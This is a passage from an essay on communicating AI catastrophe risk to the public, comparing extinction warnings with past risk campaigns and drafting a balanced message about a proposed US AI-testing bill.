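Trippenbach and colleagues give different reasons. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these reasons apply to AI. The first reason is also hard to reconcile with the nuclear petition, unless people find it easier to think about a kind of death they have seen in photographs of Hiroshima.

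One of the eight strategies that Hackenburg and colleagues compared comes closest to a direct test of response efficacy. The model gave people concrete evidence of how individual actions lead to results. This strategy should have stood out if doubt about results were the main thing that kept people from signing, but it raised signing by somewhere between 16 and 21 points, in the middle of a narrow range. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act did slightly better, at 21.2 points, and a mixture of every strategy did best, at 23.7.

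So efficacy seems to help, but it doesn't seem to be the deciding factor. This is weaker evidence about AI than about pigs or trees, though, because people may already believe that a petition can change a law on animal welfare. They have more to doubt about AI, since they have to believe that a signature influences a government, that the government can control the companies, and that this control would prevent a takeover. An experiment that explained all three steps to half of the participants who read about extinction, and then counted signatures in both halves, could show how much of the gap comes from feeling powerless.

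### Whether concern about losing control has fallen

Trippenbach and colleagues write that concern about losing control of AI has held steady at around 60% of people. They cite a 2023 UK government survey and a 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI. But the forum post reports that Seismic found concern had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. Both accounts rely on the same Seismic survey, so at least one must be misleading.

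The steady figure is better supported. Trippenbach and Scala work for Seismic, so they know its data first-hand. They also had a strong reason to report a collapse, because they argue that years of extinction warnings have failed to mobilise the public, and a fall of 31 points would have been their best evidence. They describe a single round of interviews, in June 2025, with about 2,000 people in each of five countries. To find a fall since 2023, someone would have to compare those results with an earlier survey, which may have covered other countries or asked a different question.

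Asking a different question can easily produce a gap that large. Many people will say yes if asked whether they are concerned about losing control of AI, but far fewer will pick it if asked to choose their main worries from a list. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people to name, without a list, the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next hundred years. An estimated 9% of British adults named AI, against 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear and similar weapons. Neither Trippenbach and colleagues nor the forum post quotes the question wording behind its percentages, so the 36% may well be correct for a narrower question.

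Other polling makes it look unlikely that fear of losing control nearly halved. King's College London found that the share of UK adults who think AI has more risks than benefits rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026. That question covers every kind of risk, but such a large fall in one fear would be odd while people were becoming slightly warier of AI in general.

People's steady concern about AI risk hasn't led to steady action. Trippenbach and colleagues found little interest in "AI extinction" in worldwide Google searches from 2021 to 2025, apart from a peak in May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and company heads signed a statement about the risk. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported that a teenager had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. Searches are a crude measure, since people who have already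 made up their minds don't need to look the subject up. But the timing suggests that the teenager's death led more people to search for regulation than several years of warnings about human extinction had.

### Public attention since September 2026

All these experiments took place before September 2026, when tens of millions of people saw Hubinger's post. Several things the Lab found to matter have changed since. The forum post described superintelligence as a hypothetical danger for 2030, but Christiano's estimate concerns the coming year. Coxon accused two named companies of acting irresponsibly, which gives people somebody to be angry with. Callers can also now mention bills in Congress. Each change should make a warning about extinction more likely to move people to act than it was in March.

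People's actions since then suggest a smaller shift. Almost nobody in November gave AI as the main reason for their vote, and the measures that did bring people out concerned data centres in their own towns. In London, Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI* called a national march for December 5. Its appeal lists misinformation, surveillance, environmental damage and data centres, but doesn't mention extinction. The organisers may have wanted to attract the broadest possible crowd, but that would still reflect a judgement about what persuades people to march.

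The score of 14 is therefore a poor guide to how people would respond to an extinction warning today. The gap between concern and action looks more durable, since it appeared in experiments on several topics and persisted through an autumn of intense publicity. Repeating the British trial with the same harms would show how much of extinction's low score came from the danger having seemed far away. If the score stayed near 14 even among people who now expect superintelligence within a few years, the feeling that nothing can be done would be a better explanation than distance.

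## Hazards where the public's decision was political

Governments deal with some hazards themselves and leave others to the people at risk. *Promoting Remedial Response to the Risk of Radon* (1989), by the risk-communication researcher Peter Sandman and colleagues, draws this distinction to work out what officials should tell the public in each case. When a government cleans up a toxic waste dump or regulates air pollution, its officials usually want only acquiescence from the public. American states have mostly left decisions about radon to homeowners, because the risk varies from house to house and people differ in how much of it they will accept. Hurricanes fall in between, because officials decide when people should leave but each family has to pack the car.

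Decisions left to individuals are easy to describe but can be hard to make. Sandman and colleagues surveyed 141 New Jersey residents who had found high radon levels and had asked the state for a second test. On average, they answered 85% of the factual questions about radon correctly, but knowing more didn't make people's plans match their own readings any better. Many of those the researchers interviewed wanted someone to tell them what to do.

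AI catastrophe is closer to the toxic waste dump than to radon, because homeowners can't deal with it house by house. The main difference is that companies currently make most of the decisions about AI, though governments could take them over. A hazard can also change groups. Sandman and colleagues note that a state could set a radon limit and require home sellers to prove that their houses meet it. Some citizens would press for this law and others would oppose it. People can therefore face a decision about a hazard that only institutions can manage, even if officials only want them to acquiesce.

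Researchers have used the mental-models method for decisions of this kind since its early years. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a review based on searches in 2014, found over 100 papers that used the method but only 12 that tested a finished message. At least three of those 12 were about choices that no household makes alone.

| Subject | The public choice | What the researchers found |
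|---|---|---|
| Mobile phone masts, Switzerland | Where to put them | Readers knew more and based their choice of site more on evidence |
| Low-carbon electricity, United States | Which technologies to build | Readers did better than chance on a test of knowledge |
| Nuclear power in spacecraft, United States | Whether to support its use | Readers knew more than a comparison group, but their attitudes were no different |

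So the method has never required a private protective action, but the strongest evidence that it changes behaviour comes from a randomised trial about a private decision. Teenage girls who watched a video made with the method were half as likely to be diagnosed later with a sexually transmitted disease as girls who received other material. None of the three civic trials measured political action. The reviewers suggest that attitudes may be the better measure for technologies such as nuclear energy, because individuals can't easily change their own exposure. But people can sign petitions about nuclear energy, and researchers can count the signatures, as Hackenburg and colleagues did for other causes.

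Fischhoff's slides for the National Academies list climate change, nuclear explosions and nuclear energy in space as applications, alongside breast cancer and phishing.

### Plutonium on board spacecraft

Spacecraft that travel far from the sun can't always rely on solar panels, so NASA has powered some of them with the heat from decaying plutonium. An explosion at launch, or a crash when the craft swings back past Earth to gain speed, could scatter the plutonium. A family in Florida could do little about this risk except try to influence whether NASA went ahead.

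The family would at least have known what to oppose and whom to write to. A 1977 directive requires the president's office to approve any launch of a nuclear power source, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Each mission also had a launch date. *Public, Expert, and Activist Perceptions* (Rodrigue, 1999) describes how opponents of the Cassini mission to Saturn tried to cancel its 1997 launch and then its pass by Earth in August 1999. Rodrigue argues that activists' influence on elected officials depends on how many voters the officials think agree with the activists, and whether they think those voters will turn out.

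In *The Risks of Using Nuclear Energy Sources in Space* (1992), Michael Maharik and Baruch Fischhoff studied the beliefs that people brought to this decision by comparing the mental models of 30 lay activists with an expert model of how the risks arise and how engineers control them. The activists showed a complex pattern of strengths and weaknesses, rather than a single misconception or a generally poor grasp of the subject. Maharik and Fischhoff used this pattern to recommend what a message should cover.

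Opponents' public arguments were just as mixed. Coogan (2007), in *Effectiveness of NASA Risk Communication Strategies Used for the New Horizons Mission*, reports that they feared an explosion like the one that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, and that some thought solar power would work equally well. Rodrigue adds that they accused NASA of hiding the danger. An expert model of launch accidents could help people judge the fear of an explosion, and an engineer could answer the claim about solar power. But a better account of how plutonium behaves wouldn't settle whether to trust NASA. Fischhoff observes in his 1989 guide that few risk controversies are only about the size of the risk, and that some are really about who gets the benefits or who holds political power.

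People who knew more about nuclear-powered spacecraft generally supported them more. In *Risk Knowledge and Risk Attitudes Regarding Nuclear Energy Sources in Space*, Maharik and Fischhoff (1993) found this across four studies, except in two groups from organisations with strong pro-industry or pro-environment positions. They conclude that people will view a technology more favourably if its proponents communicate their message, provided that the proponents have a legitimate case and people haven't already become too polarised.

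The test of their brochure makes it less clear that knowledge caused support. Maharik's thesis, *Public perceptions of the risks of an unfamiliar technology*, describes an experiment that compared the brochure with NASA's own material. According to the review of the method, the brochure ran to more than 50 pages, and its readers came from a nature society. They then scored higher than the comparison groups on a test of 66 statements, but were no more or less favourable to the technology. If knowledge had produced support, these readers should have been more favourable. Perhaps people who already liked space missions had learned more about them. But the researchers didn't assign readers to the brochures at random, and members of a nature society may have had firm views already.

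This is a good result for a message meant to help people choose. The brochure would have succeeded if people learned a lot from it and still disagreed, though NASA might have been disappointed.

Greater knowledge of a technology can also go with less support for it. In the seven-country survey by Lundgren and Tallberg, people who knew more about AI wanted more regulation of it. So campaigners can't assume that informing people will increase support for either the technology or its critics.

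The protests did not stop Galileo, Ulysses or Cassini from launching, although NASA and other agencies received hundreds of letters, several congressional inquiries and some lawsuits over Cassini. NASA changed how it explained the risk before the New Horizons launch in 2006, and saw far fewer protests. Coogan surveyed people to find out whether the new approach had changed their views, since protests can also decline because campaigners are tired or busy elsewhere.

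AI has no equivalent of the spacecraft rule. A company can finish a more dangerous model and start using it internally without outsiders knowing when. The MONITOR Act would come closest to such a rule, because it would require government approval before release. If people learned about a model in time, they could then raise objections to it with a particular official. The data-centre ballot measures already give voters a known proposal and a fixed date, but a data centre's link to catastrophe is much looser than that of a rocket carrying plutonium.

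### Climate change and spray cans

Climate change has no launch date either, but the public's decision was still definable because scientists had largely settled the mechanism. By the early 1990s they could say that if the planet warmed substantially, the main cause would be carbon dioxide, most of it from burning coal and oil. Anyone could then judge a policy by whether it would reduce those emissions.

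Ann Bostrom, Daniel Read and colleagues studied what Americans believed about climate change in two linked papers, both called *What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?* (1994). They interviewed some people at length and gave a questionnaire to two other groups, most of them well educated. People generally thought warming was likely and would be bad, and many believed it had already started. But they confused it with the loss of the ozone layer, and often blamed spray cans or pollution in general. When asked for remedies, they tended to suggest controlling pollution, and few mentioned carbon dioxide or energy use.

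The spray-can mistake was especially unhelpful because the United States had already banned the ozone-destroying gases from most spray cans in 1978, and many people didn't know it. Someone who wrote to Congress about spray cans in 1992 was asking for a law that already existed and that would have done little for the climate.

Travis Reynolds, Bostrom, Read and Granger Morgan gave the same questionnaire to similar people in 2009. They report in *Now What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?* (2010) that respondents rarely mentioned the ozone layer as a cause of warming any more, and were much more likely to mention energy use. Respondents had also begun to distinguish measures that would slow warming from those that are merely good for the environment. Many still didn't understand that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels was the main cause.

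These surveys were taken 17 years apart, with news coverage, films and political arguments in between, so they can't show what a good leaflet would achieve. People's understanding improved over that period, but American Democrats and Republicans moved further apart on climate change, which fits Maharik and Fischhoff's warning about polarisation.

An analyst would struggle to write the same kind of questionnaire about AI. Climate researchers could mark "spray cans are a main cause" as wrong because nearly all experts agreed that it was. Christiano would call it a dangerous mistake to believe that an AI system would never try to take control unless a person told it to, while LeCun might say that this is roughly right for a well-designed system. Until experts agree on how a takeover could happen, the expert model has to include several rival accounts.

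Mistakes about who controls AI are easier to identify. For example, someone who assumes that the federal government already has to approve powerful models before release, as it does new drugs, would see no reason to support a bill requiring approval. Her mistake is much like not knowing about the spray-can ban, except that she thinks a law exists when it doesn't. An analyst can correct her without knowing whether Christiano or LeCun is right about takeover.

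### Informing people without persuading them

In *Nonpersuasive Communication about Matters of Greatest Urgency* (2007), Fischhoff argues that climate scientists should try to inform people's choices without steering them. This kind of communication succeeds if people understand enough to choose by their own aims, even if the scientists would have chosen differently. Scientists who campaign may lose the trust that made people listen to them.

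Urgency might seem to be a reason for scientists to make recommendations. Someone who sees a child about to step in front of a lorry shouts a warning instead of offering balanced information about traffic. If AI could kill everyone within a few years, a scientist who avoids recommending anything may be leaving the public to be persuaded by Leading the Future's advertisements.

The comparison works only if the person shouting is clearly right about the lorry. Experts disagree about the size of the AI risk, and even those who fear the worst disagree about which law would help. A campaign could rush people into supporting a bill with a flaw like the one Bullock found in the Great American AI Act. The work can also be divided, with a campaigner asking people to call Congress and a scientist explaining what the bill would do, as long as neither pretends to be the other.

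### Choosing how to generate electricity

Carbon capture traps the carbon dioxide from a power station and stores it underground. Few people can do anything about it at home, but governments decide whether to subsidise it, and public opposition can stop a storage site. In *Informed Public Preferences for Electricity Portfolios with CCS and Other Low-Carbon Technologies* (2010), Lauren Fleishman, Wändi Bruine de Bruin and Granger Morgan gave 60 people from community groups in Pittsburgh balanced material about the costs and benefits of ten technologies, including coal with carbon capture, natural gas, nuclear power, wind and energy efficiency.

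Fleishman and colleagues asked people to imagine that Congress had ordered a cut in carbon dioxide from future power stations. People ranked the technologies and seven realistic combinations of them, first alone, then in small groups, then alone again. Energy efficiency came first, followed by nuclear power, coal with carbon capture, and wind. The favourite combination included all four.

A single technology can look bad until people have to say what they would build instead. Someone who dislikes both nuclear power and underground storage can reject each in a poll without noticing that she has ruled out most ways of replacing coal. Considering combinations of technologies forced people to accept some drawbacks to avoid others.

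The study was small and had no comparison group that ranked the options without the material, so it can't show how much the material changed people's minds. According to the review of the method, readers took a 15-question true-or-false test, and Fleishman and colleagues compared the results with the 50% that guessing would produce. Passing such a test shows that people absorbed the facts, but not that the facts determined their rankings.

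In a later and larger study, researchers concluded that making nuclear power safer and explaining the improvement wouldn't be enough to win people over, Carnegie Mellon University reports. Space War's *Public dread of nuclear power limits its use* describes how they asked more than 1,200 Americans to choose a mix of electricity sources that would cut carbon dioxide. Half saw the names of the sources, while the other half saw only their environmental and accident risks. Both groups saw how many people had died in each technology's worst accident. People who saw the word "nuclear" chose less nuclear power than those who didn't.

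Those people may still have been rational. The name may have reminded them that nuclear power leaves waste that lasts thousands of years, or that experts have been overconfident about it before, and the list of risks may not have covered either. Researchers could use the same design to test whether words such as "superintelligence" affect which AI rules people choose, by describing identical proposals with and without the word.

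Engineers can calculate roughly how much carbon dioxide each electricity mix would emit and how much it would cost, so Fleishman's participants could be given seven combinations that all met the same target. Citizens could also rank combinations of AI policies, such as independent testing, government approval and limits on the growth of capabilities, but nobody can calculate which combinations would bring the risk of catastrophe below, say, 1%. A balanced leaflet could describe what each rule would make companies do and which dangers it would miss, and leave readers to judge how much each rule would help.

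### Nuclear war

Nuclear war is the closest match to AI catastrophe in what people stood to lose. In the early 1980s, relations between Washington and Moscow were bad, and many Americans thought a nuclear war could end civilisation. A worried American could hope to save her family by preparing privately. T. K. Jones, a senior Pentagon official, told the journalist Robert Scheer that people could survive an attack by digging a hole, laying doors across it and piling earth on top.

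In *The Threat of Nuclear War* (1983), Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw distinguished survival-minded behaviour, such as building a shelter to live through a war, from prevention-minded political action, such as writing to officials or joining a campaign to stop one. Both start from fear of the same event, so a rise in fear alone doesn't indicate which one people will choose, or whether they will choose either. A family has a reason to build a shelter if it thinks it could survive a war but not prevent one, and a reason to campaign if it thinks the reverse.

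Digging a shelter won't protect people from an AI takeover, so they have a reason to act only if they believe they can help prevent one. This makes the decision simpler but also easier to abandon, because someone who loses faith in politics has nothing else to try.

In *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987), the psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed research on what Americans thought and did about the threat of nuclear war. The typical person thought a nuclear war unlikely and didn't expect to survive one, but seldom worried about it. The typical person also supported an agreement with the Soviet Union to freeze the number of weapons, but did nothing to bring it about. Fiske found that activists differed from others partly in being more confident that political action works. Campaigning may make people more confident, so this comparison can't show whether the confidence or the activism came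 first.

### The freeze votes of 1982

The freeze campaign gave those inactive people something to decide. Randall Forsberg, an arms-control researcher, had proposed in a short 1980 paper, *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Anyone could understand the proposal without knowing how a warhead worked.

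In 1982 campaigners put versions of the freeze proposal on the ballot in ten states. Voters approved it in nine, including California, where it won about 52%, and rejected it in Arizona. Across these states and the cities and counties that also voted, about 18 million people took part and roughly 60% voted yes. Most of them had come to vote for governors and members of Congress anyway, so Fiske's typical citizen, who would never have joined a march, could support the freeze with just one more mark on the ballot.

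The measures were only advisory. California's measure required the governor to write to the president and other federal officials urging them to propose a freeze. The House of Representatives had rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202 that August. In May 1983 it passed one by 278 to 149. The state votes may have persuaded some members, but Democrats had also gained 26 seats in the meantime, during a recession. The Senate rejected the freeze, and President Reagan never accepted it.

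In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles. The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), gives the peace movement much of the credit for the change in policy. Others credit Gorbachev, or think Reagan's military build-up pushed the Soviet Union to negotiate. Nobody knows what would have happened in the 1980s without the referendums, so a citizen deciding whether to join a similar AI campaign can't learn from them how much her vote would achieve.

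Such a campaign may take years. The state votes came two years after Forsberg's paper, and the treaty came five years after that. Christiano's estimate covers only one year, and even Hubinger's decade would leave little time for a second attempt.

A proposal to freeze AI would also be harder to write than one to freeze nuclear weapons. People knew what nuclear weapons did because two had destroyed cities, and each side could count many of the other's missile silos by satellite. AI campaigners could propose a ban on, say, training models above a certain size, but they would have to choose the size, and better training methods could soon make smaller models just as dangerous. Satellites can find a large data centre, but it looks much the same whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

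## Designing a message around a civic decision

The freeze campaigners of 1982 gave voters a proposal they could accept or reject. A bill in Congress can do the same for people who worry about AI and for people who think the worry is overblown. Suppose the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act introduce it early in 2027, and a constituent who hears about it on the news has ten minutes to spare. A message for her should help her decide whether to phone her representative and what to ask for.

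Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin (2017), in *Informing public perceptions about climate change*, write that the mental-models method can inform decisions about supporting a climate policy as well as preparing a house for a flood. They advise communicators to cover one specific behaviour at a time, because long lists of actions tend to overwhelm people.

### The caller's options

The constituent has at least five options:

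- She can ask her representative to co-sponsor the bill or vote for it.
- She can ask for a change, such as a start date sooner than 18 months after the bill becomes law.
- She can ask for something smaller. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct a government centre to track how well AI systems can develop their own successors.
- She can ask her representative to oppose the bill.
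- She can do nothing.

People who fear AI may also have reasons to oppose a bill. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the Great American AI Act. When the first version of the FRONTIER Act followed in July, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that it would override state laws immediately, while the private auditors it relied on would take years to set up.

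If she does nothing and the bill fails, some rules will still apply. California and New York have laws on frontier AI, and both already count it as a safety incident when a model deceives its developer to escape control, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Hashim and colleagues add that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. They also describe the MONITOR Act's approval system as, in effect, a formal version of what the Trump administration does now. So someone who believes the government already has a say over new models is partly right, but Congress could add a legal duty that a president couldn't drop at will.

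### From a phone call to the chance of catastrophe

In the influence diagram for this decision, arrows run from the call to the representative's vote, then to the law, then to what American AI companies do, and finally to the chance of catastrophe. A separate path runs from the law to the lead foreign companies might gain, and from there to the chance of catastrophe.

| Link | Standing | Reason |
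|---|---|---|
| Call to representative's vote | Well evidenced for one state legislature, unknown for Congress | A randomised trial in Michigan found an effect |
| Representative's vote to law | Procedure known, odds unknown | The bill also needs the Senate and usually the president |
| Law to what American companies do | Disputed | The government could block a model but might not recognise a dangerous one |
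| What American companies do to chance of catastrophe | Disputed | Experts disagree about whether AI could escape control |
| Law to foreign companies' lead | Unknown | Nobody has measured how much the rules would slow American companies |
| Foreign companies' lead to chance of catastrophe | Disputed | People disagree about how careful those companies would be |

Party leaders, lobbyists and other callers also affect the representative's vote. State laws also affect what companies do, and the speed of AI progress affects whether a federal law arrives in time.

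A company can obey a law that requires testing and still release a dangerous model if the tests are poor. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a federal framework that OpenAI had proposed and found that its outside audits and tests for severe risks relied on methods that don't yet exist. The SAFE draft differs from OpenAI's proposal, but its evaluators would also need a way to tell whether a model was dangerous.

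The call can lower the risk only if every step between it and a change in company behaviour works, and that change makes catastrophe less likely. Some readers will wrongly believe that one of these steps fails. Readers who think congressional offices ignore all calls have no reason to phone, however good they think the bill is, but the Michigan trial gives them a reason to reconsider. Doubt that anyone can test an AI model for deception is better founded, and an honest message should not try to dispel it.

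### Which facts are worth the most

We can rank the facts by estimating how much each would improve the constituent's choice. Earlier, we cautiously estimated that a call for a law that lowers the risk saves 0.0066 American lives on average. At $200,000 a life, that is worth $1,320 to someone who cares about every American. We assume that if the bill's critics are right, the bill would raise the risk by the same amount, so a call against it would also be worth $1,320. The constituent thinks there is a 60% chance that the supporters are right, and she values her ten minutes at $5.

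Given these beliefs, she should call to express support. The call is worth 0.6 × $1,320 − 0.4 × $1,320, or $264, which is far more than her time is worth. The table shows how much value further information would add.

| What she learns | How it changes her choice | Value |
|---|---|---|
| For certain, whether the bill lowers or raises the risk | She always asks for the right thing | $1,056 |
| The best arguments on both sides | She may switch to opposing the bill | $264 |
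| Whom to call and what to say | She doesn't give up | $52 |
| Whether her representative already co-sponsors the bill | She may ask for an earlier start date instead | $50 |
| That the risk is three times as high as she thought, or a third as high | Not at all | $0 |
| How engineers train AI models | Not at all | $0 |

Nobody can offer her the certainty in the top row. The row below it is calculated on the assumption that the arguments are equally likely to leave her 80% or 40% confident in the supporters, and that at 40% she calls to oppose. The $52 is based on the assumption that one reader in five would give up without a phone number to call. The $50 is based on the assumptions that there is an even chance her representative is already a co-sponsor and that asking a co-sponsor for an earlier start is worth $100.

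The size of the risk matters less here than it does for the woman deciding whether to give up her evenings, because a call costs so little. The risk would have to be more than 50 times lower than the constituent thinks for the call not to be worth making, and learning that it was that low would save her only $5. But if she counts only her own life, the call is worth far less than a cent, and none of these facts would change her decision.

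The writers should begin with what the bill would make companies do and the main argument on each side. They should then explain how to call the representative, where the representative stands and when the law would take effect. They can cover the size of the risk in a sentence or two and leave out neural networks, computer chips and the history of AI.

A message should include the technical fact that companies use powerful models internally before they release them, because it helps people choose between bills. Readers may also need to know what the bill means by "catastrophic". In the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the threshold was more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. Someone who took the word to mean human extinction would badly misjudge what such a law covers.

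Writers shouldn't use this ranking alone to decide what to include. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a review for food-safety communicators, warns that leaving out facts people want to know makes the rest less effective. It also warns against overwhelming readers with badly chosen facts, as the leaflets in medicine boxes do. If most readers ask how software could kill anyone, the writers should answer in two or three sentences, even though the answer would rarely change what readers ask their representative to do.

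### A draft of the message

A first draft might read like this:

> Should you contact your representative about the SAFE AI Act? Some leading AI researchers think there is at least a 1 in 10 chance that AI will escape human control or kill everyone within ten years. Others think the chance is close to zero. The act would put government testers inside the companies that build the most powerful AI, to test new models before the companies or the public could use them. The government could block a model that seemed too dangerous. Most of the law would start 18 months after it passed. Supporters think AI companies shouldn't be the only ones checking their own work. Opponents think the tests will slow down useful research and could help less careful foreign companies get ahead. Nobody has good tests yet for some of the dangers. Your call probably won't change your representative's mind, but in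 one experiment, calls from voters made state lawmakers more likely to back a bill. You can ask your representative to support this bill, change it or oppose it, or you can do nothing. You can call 202-224-3121 and ask for your representative's office.

Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin note that people attach very different numbers to phrases such as "very likely", so the draft gives a figure for the risk. They recommend writing at the reading level of an American 10- to 12-year-old, and report that simpler text doesn't necessarily make readers think less of a message. They also advise against listing myths beside facts, because readers may remember the myths. Later studies have often failed to find that effect, but a short leaflet has little room for myths anyway.

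After testing the draft on readers, the writers would ask experts to check that the simplified wording was still accurate. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin think it is ethically necessary to consult experts with opposing views when the subject is contested. For this message, researchers who fear a takeover and researchers who don't should both accept the opening paragraph. A sponsor of the bill and a lobbyist against it should each agree that the draft states their argument fairly.

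### Three interview questions

Three questions could open the interviews that come before any drafting:

1. "Tell me about AI and how it might affect people over the next few years."
2. "Who decides whether a company can use or release a powerful new AI model, and what could change their decision?"
3. "Suppose you were thinking about contacting your representative about AI. What might you ask for, and what do you think would happen after that?"

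The opening question doesn't mention danger, so people who bring up extinction do so unprompted. Asking who decides should show whether people think the government already controls releases or that nobody can control them. When people describe what would happen after a call, the interviewer can trace their account on the influence diagram and see where they expect the effect to stop.

These interviews take 30 to 90 minutes each. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin suggest doing 10 to 15, because further interviews usually add no new ideas. So few interviews can reveal a belief but can't show how common it is, so a larger survey comes next. The survey might show, for instance, that many people think any restriction on AI, including a ban on phones in schools, makes a takeover less likely. This would be similar to the spray-can mistake, and the writers would have to add a sentence on which rules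 apply to the most powerful models.

### Counting an informed refusal as a success

The number of people who call, which a campaigner would use to judge the message, is the wrong measure here because some people, given what they care about, should decide not to call.

Doctors face the same problem. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *A reporter's guide to medical decision making* describes a study in which physicians named the four or five facts that a patient most needed for each of ten medical decisions. For eight of the ten decisions, patients knew fewer than half of those facts. The guide also cites an analysis of 34 studies, which found that major elective surgery fell by 20% when doctors and patients made the decision together. That reduction was a success if the patients understood what they were refusing, even though a hospital that measured success by the number of operations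 would count it as a failure.

For the AI message, researchers could first agree on five essential facts with experts on both sides. They could then ask readers to mark statements true or false and say how sure they are, as Bostrom and colleagues did with the radon brochures. Confidence matters because a reader who is wrongly certain that the bill bans chatbots is in a worse position than one who admits she doesn't know. The table compares invented results for two messages, each read by 1,000 people.

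| Result | Campaign email | Decision message |
|---|---|---|
| Understood the essentials and called | 60 | 80 |
| Called without understanding them | 140 | 10 |
| Understood the essentials and chose not to call | 140 | 500 |
| Didn't call and didn't understand them | 660 | 410 |

The campaign email produced more than twice as many calls as the decision message, but the decision message produced 580 informed choices, compared with 200 from the campaign email. Calls opposing the bill count the same as calls supporting it.

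People who know the facts sometimes do nothing because they forget, not because they have decided against acting. The researchers should ask readers what they have decided, then contact them again a month later. If someone meant to call and never did, the message failed to help her follow through. Before readers see the message, the researchers should also ask them how they feel about government regulation and how much useful research they would give up for safety. If readers with opposite views all end up supporting the bill, the writers should check whether the draft pushed them toward it.

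What the comparison group receives should depend on what the researchers want to claim. To show that the message works better than a campaign email, they should give that group the email. To show that it works better than no message, Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin recommend giving the group material on an unrelated subject, because people who receive nothing are less motivated to stay in the study.

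### How well the method's messages have worked

The mental models approach has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. Of the more than 100 papers reviewed in *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, only 12 tested a message. All 12 reported some benefit, mostly in what people knew. Eleven measured knowledge, three measured attitudes and one measured behaviour. Only five randomly assigned people to messages. According to the review's summary, all 12 tested the message against a control, but its detailed results show only eight that did.

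Several features of these studies could make the method look better than it is. The researchers often wrote both the message and the questions about it, which gives people who read that message an advantage in answering. Only four studies tested the message on the people it was meant for. Studies that found no benefit may also have gone unpublished. At least one of the method's inventors took part in all seven American studies, although the reviewers saw no sign that these studies had better results than the others.

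The successful video trial with teenage girls was the study that measured behaviour. One comparison group received a book with the same information, and the girls who watched the video didn't learn significantly more than the others, so the video format may explain some of the difference in behaviour. The girls who watched it also reported less sexual activity than the others for three months, but not for the next three.

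None of the 12 studies tested whether a message helped people decide about contacting a politician, though the reviewers searched in 2014 and would have missed any later studies. On this evidence, the AI message would probably teach people something, but it might do no better than a leaflet a careful writer produced without interviews.

### When experts disagree about the effects

Critics could object that the influence diagram is mostly guesswork where it matters most, so the writers have no agreed facts to give people.

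A message can report how much experts disagree. In October 2005, before a meeting on avian flu, researchers asked public health and technology experts how likely the virus was to start spreading efficiently between people within three years. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, shows their answers in a figure, so readers can see how widely they varied. An analyst could ask 40 AI and policy experts for the probability that the SAFE Act would lower the risk of catastrophe, and print all 40 answers. The most valuable question in the constituent's decision is whether the Act would lower that risk, which a survey about the size of the risk would not address.

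Gustafson and Rice (2020) reviewed experiments on communicating uncertainty and found that portraying experts as in conflict tended to have bad effects on audiences, while giving ranges and probabilities had neutral or good effects. A message like "Most of the 40 experts gave answers between 30% and 80%" may therefore work better than "experts disagree".

Being honest about weak evidence can still make a message less persuasive. In experiments reported in *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (2022), people who learned that the evidence for a claim was of low quality trusted the claim less and relied on it less in their decisions. A campaigner would regret that, but it is reasonable, because a forecast about an untested law deserves less weight than a trial of phone calls.

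### Whether the choice of decision takes a side

A message can treat both sides of a bill fairly and still favour one by raising the subject. Someone who thinks AI extinction is science fiction might say that a leaflet about the SAFE Act makes the idea respectable, whatever else it says. Critics have good reason to ask who chose the subject. In *Baruch Fischhoff* (2020), an interview about testing messages, Fischhoff recalls that companies promoting nuclear power and biotechnology approached him and his colleagues in the 1970s. The companies believed people rejected their products out of ignorance, and they told the psychologists to "do something about it".

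The method's early interviews reduce this danger. If the people interviewed care about AI and jobs but not about an AI takeover, the researchers should consider a message about a jobs bill. Interest in controlling the pace of AI also extends well beyond campaigners. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development.

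Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin consider persuasion acceptable when the same advice is right for everyone who receives it. Officials may therefore press everyone in a flood zone to obey an evacuation order. Whether to buy flood insurance depends on a person's own preferences, so officials should inform people and let them choose. Deciding whether to support an AI bill is much more like the insurance decision, so a message about a bill should also inform people rather than press them.

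No choice of subject is completely neutral, though, because a reader who spends ten minutes on a leaflet about AI has ten minutes less for one about malaria or taxes. The organisation behind the leaflet should say who pays for it, so that readers can judge why it chose to write about AI.

### Telling people how little one call does

The cautious estimate is that one call has a 1 in 50,000 chance of changing a representative's vote. Printing that figure would discourage many people, but leaving it out might mislead them.

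The draft has a better reason for omitting the figure, which is that nobody has measured the effect of calls to Congress about AI. Readers learn, accurately, that their call probably won't change anything and that calls have worked elsewhere. If a trial produces a reliable number, the writers should include it, along with the combined effect of all the calls and the fact that a call takes ten minutes. People often treat a very small chance as zero, and these comparisons would help them see why it might still be worth taking.

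Radon leaflets have a milder version of the same problem. About fourteen in fifteen homeowners who test find they don't need a repair, and leaflets give people the odds anyway. Some readers who learn the truth about what one call can do will decide to spend the ten minutes on something else. Under the test above, that informed refusal is a success.

### Readers who face other decisions

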